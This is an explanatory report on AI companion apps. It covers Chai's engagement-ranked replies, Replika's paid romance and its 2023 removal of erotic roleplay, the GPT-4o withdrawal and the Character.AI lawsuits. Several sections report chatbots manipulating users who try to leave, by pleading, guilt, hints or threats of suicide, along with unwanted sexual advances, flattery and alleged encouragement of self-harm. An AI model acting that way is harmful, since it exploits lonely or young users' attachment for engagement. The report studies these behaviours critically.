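Chai, an app whose characters act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction, trained a model on whether users kept talking. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) published the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, using language models that are tiny by today's standards. Preference training usually relies on people comparing replies, but the researchers found this slow and expensive, so they took their labels from what users did.

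They began with an openly available language model and trained it further on novels, because ordinary conversation data had made it dull. Then they gathered millions of replies that the app had already sent. In the simplest version, they labeled a reply engaging if the user wrote back and unengaging if it was the last one in the conversation. They used these examples to train a small second model to estimate the probability that a user would respond to a new reply. After that, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message, the second model scored them, and the app showed the user only the highest-scoring one.

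This method leaves the chatbot unchanged but can greatly change what users see. Suppose 30 percent of the chatbot's drafts end with a question and the scoring model always prefers those. The chance that at least one of four drafts ends with a question is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent, so about three in four replies would end with one.

Chai tested the system by giving some users the scored replies and others the ordinary ones. Conversations with the scored replies were up to 70 percent longer. The company also followed separate groups of at least 10,000 new users each to see how many were still using the app 30 days after their first conversation. The best version raised this retention rate by a relative 30 percent, so if 10 newcomers in 100 would otherwise have stayed, 13 would have stayed with the new system.

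The results depended heavily on what the second model was trained to predict. When trained only on whether the conversation continued, it made conversations 24 percent longer and raised retention by 12 percent. A version trained only to avoid replies that users had rejected by pressing the button for a new one made conversations 4 percent longer but raised retention by 25 percent. Combining the two gave the best result. Irvine and colleagues also tried training on star ratings, but the replies that people rated highest were not especially the ones that kept them talking. A model that predicted which replies would earn the full four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2 percent, with a margin of error twice that size.

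The continuation labels are misleading when users want to leave. A user who writes "good night" and gets a "good night" back usually stops there, so the labels count the polite reply as a failure. A scoring model trained on enough such cases would favour any reply that got the user to send another message.

### Paying for a closer relationship

Replika earned its money from subscriptions, and the kind of relationship a user could have with the companion depended on whether they paid. Free users got a friend to chat with. Ynetnews describes a $70 premium version with more advanced language, in-app purchases, and deeper romantic and erotic conversation.

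An app that shows advertisements earns more with every extra hour of use, but a subscriber on a flat plan pays the same for ten minutes a day as for ten hours, and long conversations cost the company more in computing. A company that sells subscriptions therefore needs free users to want more than friendship and paying users to want the relationship to continue. When romance requires a paid tier, a user who starts to have feelings for the companion has a reason to subscribe.

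None of the stories that came before Replika has a companion designed to keep people talking and paying. Dick's families pay for a stronger machine, and Sai's assistant makes money for its company through his data and shopping. The later *Blade Runner 2049* comes closest, when K buys a portable projector so that Joi can leave the flat with him.

Companies can sell intimacy without swindling their customers. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed a 20-year-old man whose companion on the app Kindroid shares his experience of autism and of a family that doesn't understand it. He thinks the $40 he pays is worth it for his mental health. He also said he had wanted to leave Kindroid but was drawn back because the characters could wave and their mouths moved when they talked.

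### Saying goodbye

People often say goodbye to a companion before closing the app, which gives the software a last chance to keep them talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in 11 to 23 percent of conversations on three chatbots, and in more than half of the longest ones.

They then tested how six popular apps replied when a user said goodbye. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and announced that it was leaving, with a line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers read 200 replies from each app and marked those containing emotional attempts to keep the user from leaving. These made up 59 percent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 percent from Talkie, 31 percent from Replika, 26.5 percent from Character.AI and 13.5 percent from Chai. Flourish, a wellness app,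 had none. The 37 percent quoted in newspapers and the paper's abstract is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31 percent.

Some of this may be playacting. On Character.AI and similar apps the researchers talked to popular characters, and a vampire who seizes the user's arm may be acting out the scene she chose. The results also don't closely match how the apps make money. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, yet they include both the highest scores and the lowest of the five. Chai had published a method for training on continued conversation two years earlier, but it let people leave more readily than its rivals did. The company may have changed its system by then, but its score is a reason not to infer a firm's methods from its incentives.

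To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell, after which they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Jessie answered the farewell with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the apps. Another 1,137 people read one such exchange, supposedly from an imaginary company's app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

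| Reply to the user's goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average extra time in the chat | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hinting at something left to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
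| Pleading that it exists only for the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

(A few of the apps' replies simply ignored the goodbye, and some probably combined two tactics, since the full list adds up to more than 100 percent.)

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than a plain goodbye did. The most effective was a hint that Jessie wanted to say one more thing, after which people sent 3.6 more messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a plain goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to 14 times, which sounds larger than it is because hardly anyone stays after a plain goodbye. Measured by time, the most effective reply kept people 82 seconds longer.

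The replies kept people talking by making them curious or angry, and enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. One offered to come back after eight o'clock. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't need a relationship to work. But the participants were paid, didn't know the companion, and had said goodbye because they were instructed to. Somebody who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might feel guilt that they didn't.

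The last column of the table shows how these tactics can hurt the company. Pleading and restraint made people much more inclined to quit, to warn others and to think that the company deserved to be sued. After the first experiment, participants complained on Reddit that the chatbot was clingy, and one said it reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. Readers rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but no more of a reason to leave.

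A company that tuned its farewells purely for profit would therefore use hints and seldom plead. But pleas were more common than hints in the apps' farewells, although they kept people for less than half as long and pushed far more of them towards leaving. This suggests that nobody had worked out the wording in advance. Some of it may come from the fiction in the models' training data. De Freitas and colleagues say the behaviour could come from training for engagement, the developers' instructions, or a by-product of other training, but they don't settle which. Quartz's claim that real companions manipulate because "that's what they're designed to do" goes further than this evidence supports, though a company that can measure the behaviour and leaves it in place has also made a choice.

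### Companions that won't let go

Chen and Hiniker's September 2026 study examines the same behaviour over whole relationships. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions repeatedly ended their turns with a question, told users that they needed them, and pushed the relationship towards love. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, however much she swore that she did. Another woman decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion said that it had missed her.

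In the most extreme case, a woman on Character.AI began a relationship with a character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a book. The character called her an idiot, told her what not to wear, and threatened to kill himself when she tried to break up with him. This frightened her even though she knew he wasn't real.

Chen and Hiniker coin the term "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship, benefiting the product at the user's expense. They compare companions with dating apps, which sent people teasers such as "someone likes you" to get them to subscribe, until American regulators took action against Match Group. They can't establish how common the behaviour is, because they found their volunteers partly through public posts about AI relationships. They also had no access to the companies, so they inferred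 from what the companions wrote that the systems are designed to hold on to users.

Some of their own cases suggest that the profit motive is only part of the explanation. At least five of the 16 had fallen for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. When a man whose partner was ChatGPT mentioned that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, leave general assistants out of their analysis of the companion business because the companies that make them have markedly different financial incentives. If these assistants also produce clingy replies, part of that behaviour probably comes from how language models play a lover, regardless of who sells them.

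### When pleasing people pays

Muldoon and Parke argue that AI companion companies face an "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which they can profit by prolonging the loneliness they promise to relieve. Their argument is theoretical, and they concede that the interests of company and user partly coincide, since people pay for a service they value. The disagreement is over how much those interests coincide.

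Chai's results support the companies more than one might expect. Avoiding replies that users had rejected improved retention twice as much as predicting whether they would go on talking, and customers would consider that good service. XiaoIce's designers accepted shorter conversations in return for usefulness. The woman whose Character.AI boyfriend threatened suicide told Chen and Hiniker that she is now scared to try another AI relationship, so the manipulation lost the industry a customer. Flourish, a public benefit corporation with no paid extras at the time of the audit, let every user leave without pressing them to stay. Quartz's claim that no company would build a companion like that is therefore too strong, although Flourish isn't much of a test of whether such a companion is profitable, because it sold no premium version.

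People can return to something for reasons other than being well served by it. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. In Kirk's trial, some people came to want an AI companion more while liking it less. A company that measures only whether users come back can't distinguish them from the man who is happy with his $40 subscription.

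Customers also punish only what bothers them. They resent a companion that pleads or grabs, and a competitive market might well drive out such behavior, much as the crew of Adams's spaceship would have liked to get rid of its computer. A hint that there is one more thing to say doesn't drive customers away, so competition gives the company no reason to stop using it. Liu foresaw this in his 2012 story, where Sai accepts Tilly's coupons every day without complaint and reaches for the off switch only when she interrupts a silence on his date.

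## What happened when Replika removed erotic roleplay, and had any story imagined it?

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika without announcing it. Many users found that their companions had the same names and faces but no longer behaved like lovers. In Ken Liu's "The Perfect Match", by contrast, Sai can't get his assistant to stay switched off.

### A paid and advertised feature

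Erotic roleplay, or ERP, is sexual conversation in which the companion plays a partner. Kuyda says that Luka never intended to offer it. In Replika's early days, people scripted most of the emotional dialogue, which limited what the companion could say. By early 2023, a language model was generating 80 to 90 percent of the dialogue and could continue almost any conversation a user started. In The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*, Kuyda says the turn to romance began around 2018. Luka considered limiting romantic conversations then, but let them continue because users said they helped with loneliness and sadness.

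Vice reported that sexual conversation came with Replika's paid tier, and that advertisements encouraged lonely people to pay for it or for "spicy selfies", suggestive pictures of the companion. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* describes the campaign on social media in late 2022, with promises such as "hot roleplay" and "chat on ANY topic".

Luka and a former senior employee disagree about how deliberate Replika's sexual content was. In Tong's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), a Reuters report, Replika's former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, says that Luka emphasized sexual content once it saw that such content could bring in subscriptions. Rodichev by then ran a rival chatbot company. Kuyda replied that Luka had never promised adult content. She said it had briefly advertised "NSFW" ("not suitable for work") pictures during an experiment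 with "hot selfies", which she didn't consider sexual because the Replikas weren't fully naked. The advertisements make her denial hard to accept.

By January 2023, some users were complaining to Vice that their companions made unwanted sexual advances, even in the free version. One man said his Replika had tried to act out a rape after he told it to stop.

### The order from Italy

On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. Most of the grounds in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) concern children. Replika asked for only a name, an email address and a gender to open an account. It didn't block users who said they were under age, and press tests had found that it gave children wholly unsuitable replies. Users had also complained of inappropriate sexual content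 in app store reviews.

The Garante also thought that an app sold as a way to improve people's mood could increase the risk to emotionally fragile users. It found that the privacy policy didn't explain how Luka used children's data or on what legal basis. Luka couldn't rely on a contract as that basis, because children can't make such a contract under Italian law.

Luka had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and it blocked Replika in Italy in response. The Garante hadn't told the company to remove erotic roleplay, and its order applied only to users in Italy.

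### "A shell of her former self"

Within days of the order, users in all countries began reporting that the erotic features had gone, according to The Conversation's *I tried the Replika AI companion*. Companions answered advances with "let's change the subject", and some seemed not to remember who their users were. For a while nobody outside Luka could tell whether the change was permanent. When Vice tested the app, Replika mostly deflected requests for sex one day and suggested a make-out session the next.

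Kuyda wrote on Reddit that the company had added "additional safety measures and filters to support more types of friendship and companionship", but did not specify them. Moderators of the Replika forum posted links to suicide hotlines.

Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, had spent three years with a Replika called Lily Rose, and the app listed them as married. His wife didn't take the relationship seriously and allowed it. He told Tong that Lily Rose was now "a shell of her former self" and that she knew it. Some days he caught glimpses of the old Lily Rose before she turned cold again. He felt he could tell hardly anyone about his grief. Another user, Andrew McCarroll, had started using Replika with his wife's blessing while she was ill, and said the company had in effect lobotomized his companion.

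People who had never wanted sex from the app also noticed a difference. TheGamer quotes a parent whose non-verbal autistic daughter used Replika with the filters already on. The daughter noticed that it behaved differently, and she missed her friend so much that the parent took the app away. The Decoder reported that, according to Reddit users, the new filter sometimes blocked relationship talk that wasn't erotic.

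### Did the regulator cause it?

Many accounts treat the removal as a result of the Italian order. De Freitas and colleagues, for example, write that Luka acted in response to it. The Garante's order came before the grief that made the case famous, but Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) reverse the sequence in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, writing that Italian regulators banned Replika after users reported emotional dependence and grief.

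The order can't fully explain the removal. Luka met the order's main demand by blocking one country, and it could have added an age check without changing the app for adults elsewhere.

But the order may have frightened the company into doing more than it had to. The possible fine was €20 million, then about $21.5 million. Lincoln Daily News' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* put Replika's revenue at around $2 million a month, so one fine could have taken nearly eleven months of revenue, and regulators in other European countries apply the same law.

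Kuyda told Tong that neither the ban nor pressure from investors had played a part in removing erotic roleplay, and that she wanted to draw the line at "PG-13 romance". According to The Decoder, she said that Luka had been preparing the filters since long before the order and couldn't yet make an unfiltered model safe for everyone.

Luka gave the Garante a different impression in a letter of 31 March 2023 asking it to lift the Italian block. According to the Garante's final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the letter listed what Luka had done "with specific reference to the Garante's decision", including restricting sexual conversation to people who had been active users on 1 February.

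Luka had reason to slant each version, because it wanted its customers to believe it had acted on principle and the regulator to believe it had complied. The letter also describes the rules after Luka had restored erotic roleplay for older users, so it isn't direct evidence of why the company removed it.

The complaints in January could have prompted both the order and the filters. The Garante relied on press tests and users' reviews, and Luka could have read the same reviews. Investors may also have mattered, despite what Kuyda says. Tong reports that many venture capital firms won't invest in pornography, and that Character.AI raised more than $200 million soon after it cleaned up its app. Character.AI says it never supported pornographic content. Two of Luka's board members came from investment firms, and neither answered Tong's questions.

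Luka was probably already worried about sexual content, and the order probably made it act faster and more bluntly. The public statements don't show when the company decided to remove erotic roleplay.

### Giving the partners back

On 24 March 2023, seven weeks after the change, Kuyda announced that users who had joined before 1 February, but not newer ones, could switch back to the earlier version. Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023) quotes her post, in which she wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Luka planned to build a separate romance app with help from psychologists and relationship experts.

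Butterworth switched the old Lily Rose back on early the next morning and said, "Oh, it feels wonderful to have her back."

According to Kuyda, only a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched by that day, the first. This suggests that the people grieving on the forums were a minority, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many users were eligible. Replika claimed 2 million users at the time, 250,000 of them paying. If Kuyda was counting all 2 million, two percent would be 40,000 people. Most of them would have been subscribers, because ERP was a paid feature. For comparison, 40,000 is about a sixth of the number of subscribers.

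The outcry didn't obviously drive customers away. Kahn (2023) reported in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* that by July the company was claiming 500,000 paying subscribers.

The case in Italy went on for two more years. In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend its block if Luka added age checks and a clearer privacy policy, and Luka promised that Italian users would get romance but no sex. In May 2025 the Garante announced a €5 million fine. According to its press release *AI* (2025), the grounds were that on 2 February 2023 Luka had no proper legal basis for using people's data, an inadequate privacy policy and no age checks. The Garante also found the newer age checks deficient because, for example, a user could open an account with a false date of birth, then change it to the true one and keep using the app.

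None of these grounds concerns the users whose companions changed overnight. Luka appealed, and the fine may be overturned. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the same authority's €15 million fine against OpenAI on a procedural point, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) reports.

### How attached the users were

De Freitas and colleagues ran five studies around these events. For the first, they recruited 101 Replika users on Reddit and asked them to rate eight relationships, which ranged from a stranger to a close family member and included a favorite brand and a favorite app. Participants rated how much they could count on each, how satisfied they were with the relationship and how close they felt. They showed closeness by choosing one of seven pairs of circles with increasing overlap.

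Replika scored higher than a close friend, and everything else except a close family member, on all three questions. The paper's abstract describes the friend as "their best human friend", but the survey had no question about a best friend.

In the second study, 120 users imagined never again interacting with something they valued because it had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale of expected mourning, they rated Replika 64, a favorite brand 47 and a pet 75. Replika scored higher than every object and program on the list, including a car, a voice assistant and a game character. The researchers asked about disappointment separately so that people would not use the mourning question to express annoyance. Users expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favorite app as to lose Replika (75 in both cases), but they expected to mourn Replika more.

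Both samples consist of enthusiasts. Replika's chief executive helped the researchers post the second survey on the company's official forum and chat channel, and 49 percent of respondents called their Replika a partner. The average age was 31 in the first study and 52 in the second, so the samples depended heavily on where the researchers recruited. The studies show how strongly devoted users can feel, but not how typical users feel.

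For the third study, the team collected all 12,793 archived posts, by 3,784 people, from January and February 2023 on forums with "replika" in their names. They labeled each post as positive, negative or neutral using a language model that other researchers had trained on 198 million tweets. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before 3 February to about 141 a day afterwards, and positive ones rose from about 24 to about 60.

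The sixfold rise in negative posts came partly from an increase in posting overall. Total posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, while the negative share rose from about a quarter to nearly two-fifths. That is still a large shift, and it lasted nearly a month.

De Freitas and colleagues checked whether negative posts on the forums rise every February. The average daily share of negative posts rose by eleven percentage points in 2023 but fell by one point in the same weeks of 2022. It also fell by four points after a June 2023 update called "Ask Replika", so neither the season nor the mere fact of an update explains the reaction.

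Posts that mentioned mental health problems, in phrases such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of all posts. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Many customers were evidently angry about money, as one would expect when any company removes a feature that people have paid for.

The automatic labels are rough. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had marked as sad, 65 expressed sadness explicitly, and 40 tied it to losing their Replika. The software also labeled more posts "joyful" after the update, but many of these were jokes, sarcasm and fond memories.

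Replika also changed in ways other than the removal of ERP. Luka told PC Gamer that the new filters had bugs and that the app was moving to a new conversation model, and users complained that ordinary conversation had become worse. The study therefore measures the reaction to everything that happened that month, including the news from Italy and the anger that users picked up from one another.

### Identity discontinuity

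De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to identity discontinuity, the user's sense that the companion is no longer the same individual after a change. They draw on earlier research into how people judge whether someone is still the same person, which found that moral character and personality matter more than memory. Similarly, when people care for a relative with dementia, changes in the relative's morality or personality disturb their sense of who the relative is more than forgetfulness does.

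A companion app's layered design makes such a break easy to produce. If a company filtered the replies of Sam, the companion who asked about the nursing interview, the face, persona and saved facts would stay the same. But when the user wrote something affectionate, the reply would be polite and evasive, and she would have to decide whether Sam had lost interest in her or whether this was still Sam. Butterworth, whose Lily Rose still had her pink hair, wavered between these two explanations.

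In the fourth study the team ran an experiment to test this idea, because forum posts can't prove what caused what. They asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion was unchanged, while others read that it had lost interest in deep conversation, rejected their attempts to spend time together and was cold towards them. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original companion. Participants then rated how much they would mourn, whether the companion was still the same, and how much they valued the app.

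The fifth study, with 302 users, tested improvements to a companion. One group imagined that it understood language and emotion far better than before. Another imagined that it could now talk to thousands of people at once, was talking to over 8,000 others, and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. The second scenario came from *Her*, in which Samantha gives Theodore almost the same numbers.

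| Experiment | Imagined update | Expected mourning (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Coldness | No change | 8 |
| Coldness | No change, with the option to go back | 16 |
| Coldness | The companion turns cold | 51 |
| Coldness | The companion turns cold, with the option to go back | 39 |
| Improvement | No change | 14 |
| Improvement | Better understanding of language | 21 |
| Improvement | Talks to 8,000 others and loves 600 of them | 40 |

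The option to go back to the earlier version reduced by about a quarter people's mourning for a companion that had turned cold. They still mourned much more than people whose companion hadn't changed, which suggests that Kuyda's remedy helped but couldn't undo the harm. Offering the option when nothing had changed made people slightly sadder, perhaps because they suspected a hidden change.

The team had predicted that the offer would console people who already felt their companion was gone. Their later analysis suggested that people who can go back are less likely to conclude that it has gone in the first place.

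In the improvement experiment, participants agreed that both updated companions were technically more capable. Yet even the one that merely understood them better seemed to them a somewhat different individual (46 on the identity discontinuity scale, compared with 18 for an unchanged companion), and they expected to mourn a little.

In both experiments, people who saw a bigger break in identity also expected to mourn more. This is weaker support for the explanation than it looks, because participants answered all the questions on one page, and someone who disliked the update could have marked everything high. Participants were also only imagining an update, and most people in the fourth study thought of their companion as a friend and didn't pay for it, so they had less to lose than Butterworth did. The experiments show that a colder companion makes people expect to grieve, and the forum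 posts show that real users did grieve after a change, so together they make a better case than either does alone.

### When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o

Something similar to the improvement experiment happened with ChatGPT a year later. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it presented as a better model, and withdrew GPT-4o at the same time. Many users protested. Some had relied on GPT-4o as a friend or a partner and found its successor cold. OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for them too, this time with about two weeks' notice, and users protested again.

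TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025), a summary of an interview, reports that Kuyda had been through user revolts like this one many times. She compared upgrading the model behind an existing companion to replacing somebody's partner, and said the switch does more damage the closer the relationship is. She also predicted that by 2030 most people would use one AI for tasks and another for companionship, which would benefit a company that sells AI companions.

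The protests show that a general assistant can provoke the same reaction as Replika, but not how common that reaction was, since the protesters were a small share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Some of what they missed may also have been flattery. OpenAI had made GPT-4o too fawning in an April 2025 update, and although it withdrew that update, users who liked an agreeable companion would have noticed a more reserved model.

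### Makers who take the companion back

"We wanted to build *Her*," Kuyda says in New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*. During the protests of 2023, a Replika user wrote on Reddit that this was *Her* with a different ending, in which the company that made Samantha deletes her. In Jonze's film, Samantha leaves of her own accord. The film doesn't suggest that the seller might end the relationship, though some older stories do.

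In Tanith Lee's novel *The Silver Metal Lover* (1981), a company called Electronic Metals releases a line of robots that work as performers and sexual companions. Jane, a lonely 16-year-old whose rich mother decides what she thinks and wears, falls in love with one of them, a musician called Silver, before she realizes he is a robot. To save him from being dismantled, she buys him with a loan, using the name of her 18-year-old friend Egyptia because she is a minor herself. Jane sells her belongings, leaves home and lives with Silver, and they earn money by performing in the street.

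Then Electronic Metals recalls its robots. The couple try to leave the city, but Egyptia, an actress who fears that robots will take actors' jobs, has called the police. The company takes Silver apart. Jane tries to kill herself, and her friend Clovis saves her. Later, at a séance, Silver's spirit tells her to go on living.

Lee published the novel 36 years before Replika's launch, and she got the outcome largely right. A company withdraws a product that its owner has come to love, and her grief endangers her life. The recall is also fairly similar to Replika's change, since in both cases the company acts for its own reasons and the user has no say.

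Lee has a child get a sexual companion by giving someone else's details, which is close to what the Garante feared. But the people who mourned their Replikas in 2023 were mostly adults, as far as the surveys show, and some were married middle-aged men.

The story differs from the Replika case in what the owner loses. Jane loses Silver's body but keeps the person, because he is himself until the company destroys him and his spirit survives where the company can't reach it. Replika's users still had the companion on their phones but felt that the person had gone. PC Gamer quoted one user who called their Replika a "husk Luka keeps alive to lure me back". Jane can also run away with Silver, because he is a physical object that the company has to come and collect. This wasn't possible with Lily Rose, because the model that wrote her replies was on Luka's computers.

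Asimov came closer to the Replika removal in "Satisfaction Guaranteed", where U.S. Robots takes Tony back from Claire and decides to redesign the model so that it no longer seems to fall in love. Like Luka, the company removes the romance and intends to keep selling the product. But the redesign affects only future customers, so Claire remembers Tony as he was and never has to live with a version that changes the subject, as Replika's companions did.

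Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) has no recall and no villain. A company called Blue Gamma sells digital animals called digients, which learn to speak and which their owners raise in a virtual world. Sales fall, many customers get bored and suspend their pets, and the company closes, but a few owners carry on. Years later most people have moved to a newer virtual world, and the digients can't follow unless somebody pays to rewrite the program they run on. The remaining owners keep them in a private copy of the old world, where the digients have hardly anyone to talk to.

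A company called Binary Desire offers to pay for the rewriting if it can copy the digients and train the copies as sexual partners for its customers. The owners are torn, and one of them, Derek, finally agrees on behalf of his digient Marco, who wants to do it.

In Chiang's story, a company proposes using companions for sex, which troubles the people who love them. Replika instead withdrew the sexual use, and the people who loved the companions wanted it back. Chiang also didn't foresee an update that changes a companion's character overnight. The digients in his story change slowly, as children do, and their owners want them to change.

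Chiang saw better than Lee or Asimov that a companion made of software depends on a company's finances and on whether anybody maintains the code. In his story, the firm that made the pets stops earning enough to keep going. It hasn't hooked the owners for profit and has no wish to hurt them.

The pet owners in Chiang's story have one protection that Replika users lack. They hold their digients' data and can run them themselves, so the pets survive after Blue Gamma closes. Replika users can only choose among the versions that Luka still offers. The day after Luka gave him back the old Lily Rose, Butterworth was already asking whether she would become "an obsolete model, forgotten by the developers".

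## What happened at Character.AI, and had any story imagined it?

Luka stayed in business after changing Replika's companions, but the company behind Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026. Two years earlier, a mother in Florida had sued it over the death of her son, and it had since shut teenagers out of the open-ended chats that had made it popular. By December 2026, its users' conversations were part of a bankruptcy sale.

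### A library anyone could add to

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas were principal engineers on LaMDA, Google's language model for open-ended conversation, which the company decided not to release. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a 2023 interview in which Shazeer said that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything", and that a start-up could move faster. Character.AI opened to the public on 16 September 2022.

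The founders started Character.AI in November 2021, so the complaint wrongly dates their departure from Google to after June 2022, when the engineer Blake Lemoine caused a public row by saying that LaMDA was sentient. But they opened the app three months after the row, so they could have known what worried Google.

Users wrote most of the characters and published them for everyone else. A child could find figures from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street* on the app, and also characters that called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a blog summary of a court filing by the states, says that Americans had opened more than 21.6 million accounts by 13 March 2025, and that over 2.1 million of these, about one in ten, gave an age under 18. The states argue that the company didn't check ages adequately between 2022 and 2025, so the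 true share of minors is probably higher.

Investors valued Character.AI at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue. In August 2024 Google licensed its technology and rehired the founders and dozens of their colleagues, and Character.AI continued without them. Harrison Dupré puts the deal at $2.7 billion.

### What the families alleged and what the court decided

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. She alleged that a chatbot on the app had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

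Other families also sued. A mother from East Texas, who gave only her initials, told a Senate subcommittee in the *Testimony of A.F.* (2025) that she was the second person in the United States to bring such a suit, on behalf of her autistic son. The parents of a girl who had died sued in Colorado, and their lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center accused the company of knowingly designing chatbots to manipulate vulnerable children.

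No trial ever tested these claims. A jury would have had to weigh the chats against everything else in a child's life, because a teenager who is already in distress may talk to a chatbot more as a result. Surveys of adult users are hard to interpret for the same reason.

The only important ruling came early in Garcia's case. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment protects what its characters say, as it protects films and games. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the claims go ahead. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a defective product where the complaint concerned its design, such as a missing age check, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

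A judge deciding such a motion has to assume the plaintiff's account is true, so the order didn't find that the app had caused the boy's death. It also left open, for later in the case, whether chatbots are products and whether they are protected speech. Humanoid Liability's *Character.AI Wrongful Death & Self-Harm Litigation*, an online legal guide, overstates the ruling in saying it "established" that chatbots are products and not protected speech.

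In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia, as the Reuters reporter Horwitz (2026) writes in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. Rallies' *Character.AI to Settle State Lawsuits Over Teen Suicide After $2.7B Google Agreement* lists settlements with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. The settlements ended the claims without deciding who was right. Character.AI says it prioritises its users' safety, and Google says it played no part in developing the app.

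### Closing the chats to teenagers

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. The company promised new ways for teenagers to make videos and stories with characters, and a system for estimating users' ages. It told Fortune (2025) that it was responding at least partly to regulators' questions.

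The company called these steps "extraordinary" and more conservative than its peers' (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, told Bloomberg Government that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen a company take responsibility this way (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*).

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, which Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first case of its kind by a state. Kentucky alleges that a child can still reach the open-ended chats by entering a false birthdate, much as the Italian authority found with Replika. It also alleges that Stories, the feature the company offered teenagers instead of those chats, includes explicit romance and violence. More broadly, it accuses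 the founders of putting growth and future profits ahead of children's safety.

The state had blacked out many of the details, but on 7 October 2026 it filed an unredacted version. It describes chats from 2025 in which characters allegedly insulted users or encouraged them to harm themselves. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear and that the filing doesn't give every user's age, though it says some were children. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tested the app afterwards and couldn't reproduce the behaviour. One reporter's test is weak evidence about an app with millions of characters, and the company had added tools for users in crisis since the chats took place.

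### Bankruptcy and auction

Five days after the new filing, on 12 October, the company entered Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law that lets a business keep running while a court supervises its rescue or sale. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that the reasons its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court included high legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' fear of the lawsuits. Adams also said that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million and says the company blamed high development costs.

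The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, or about 70 cents for each of the 12 million monthly users Adams reported. He said those users averaged two hours a day on the app, but even with that much use, the company did not earn enough to pay for the computing, the staff and the lawyers.

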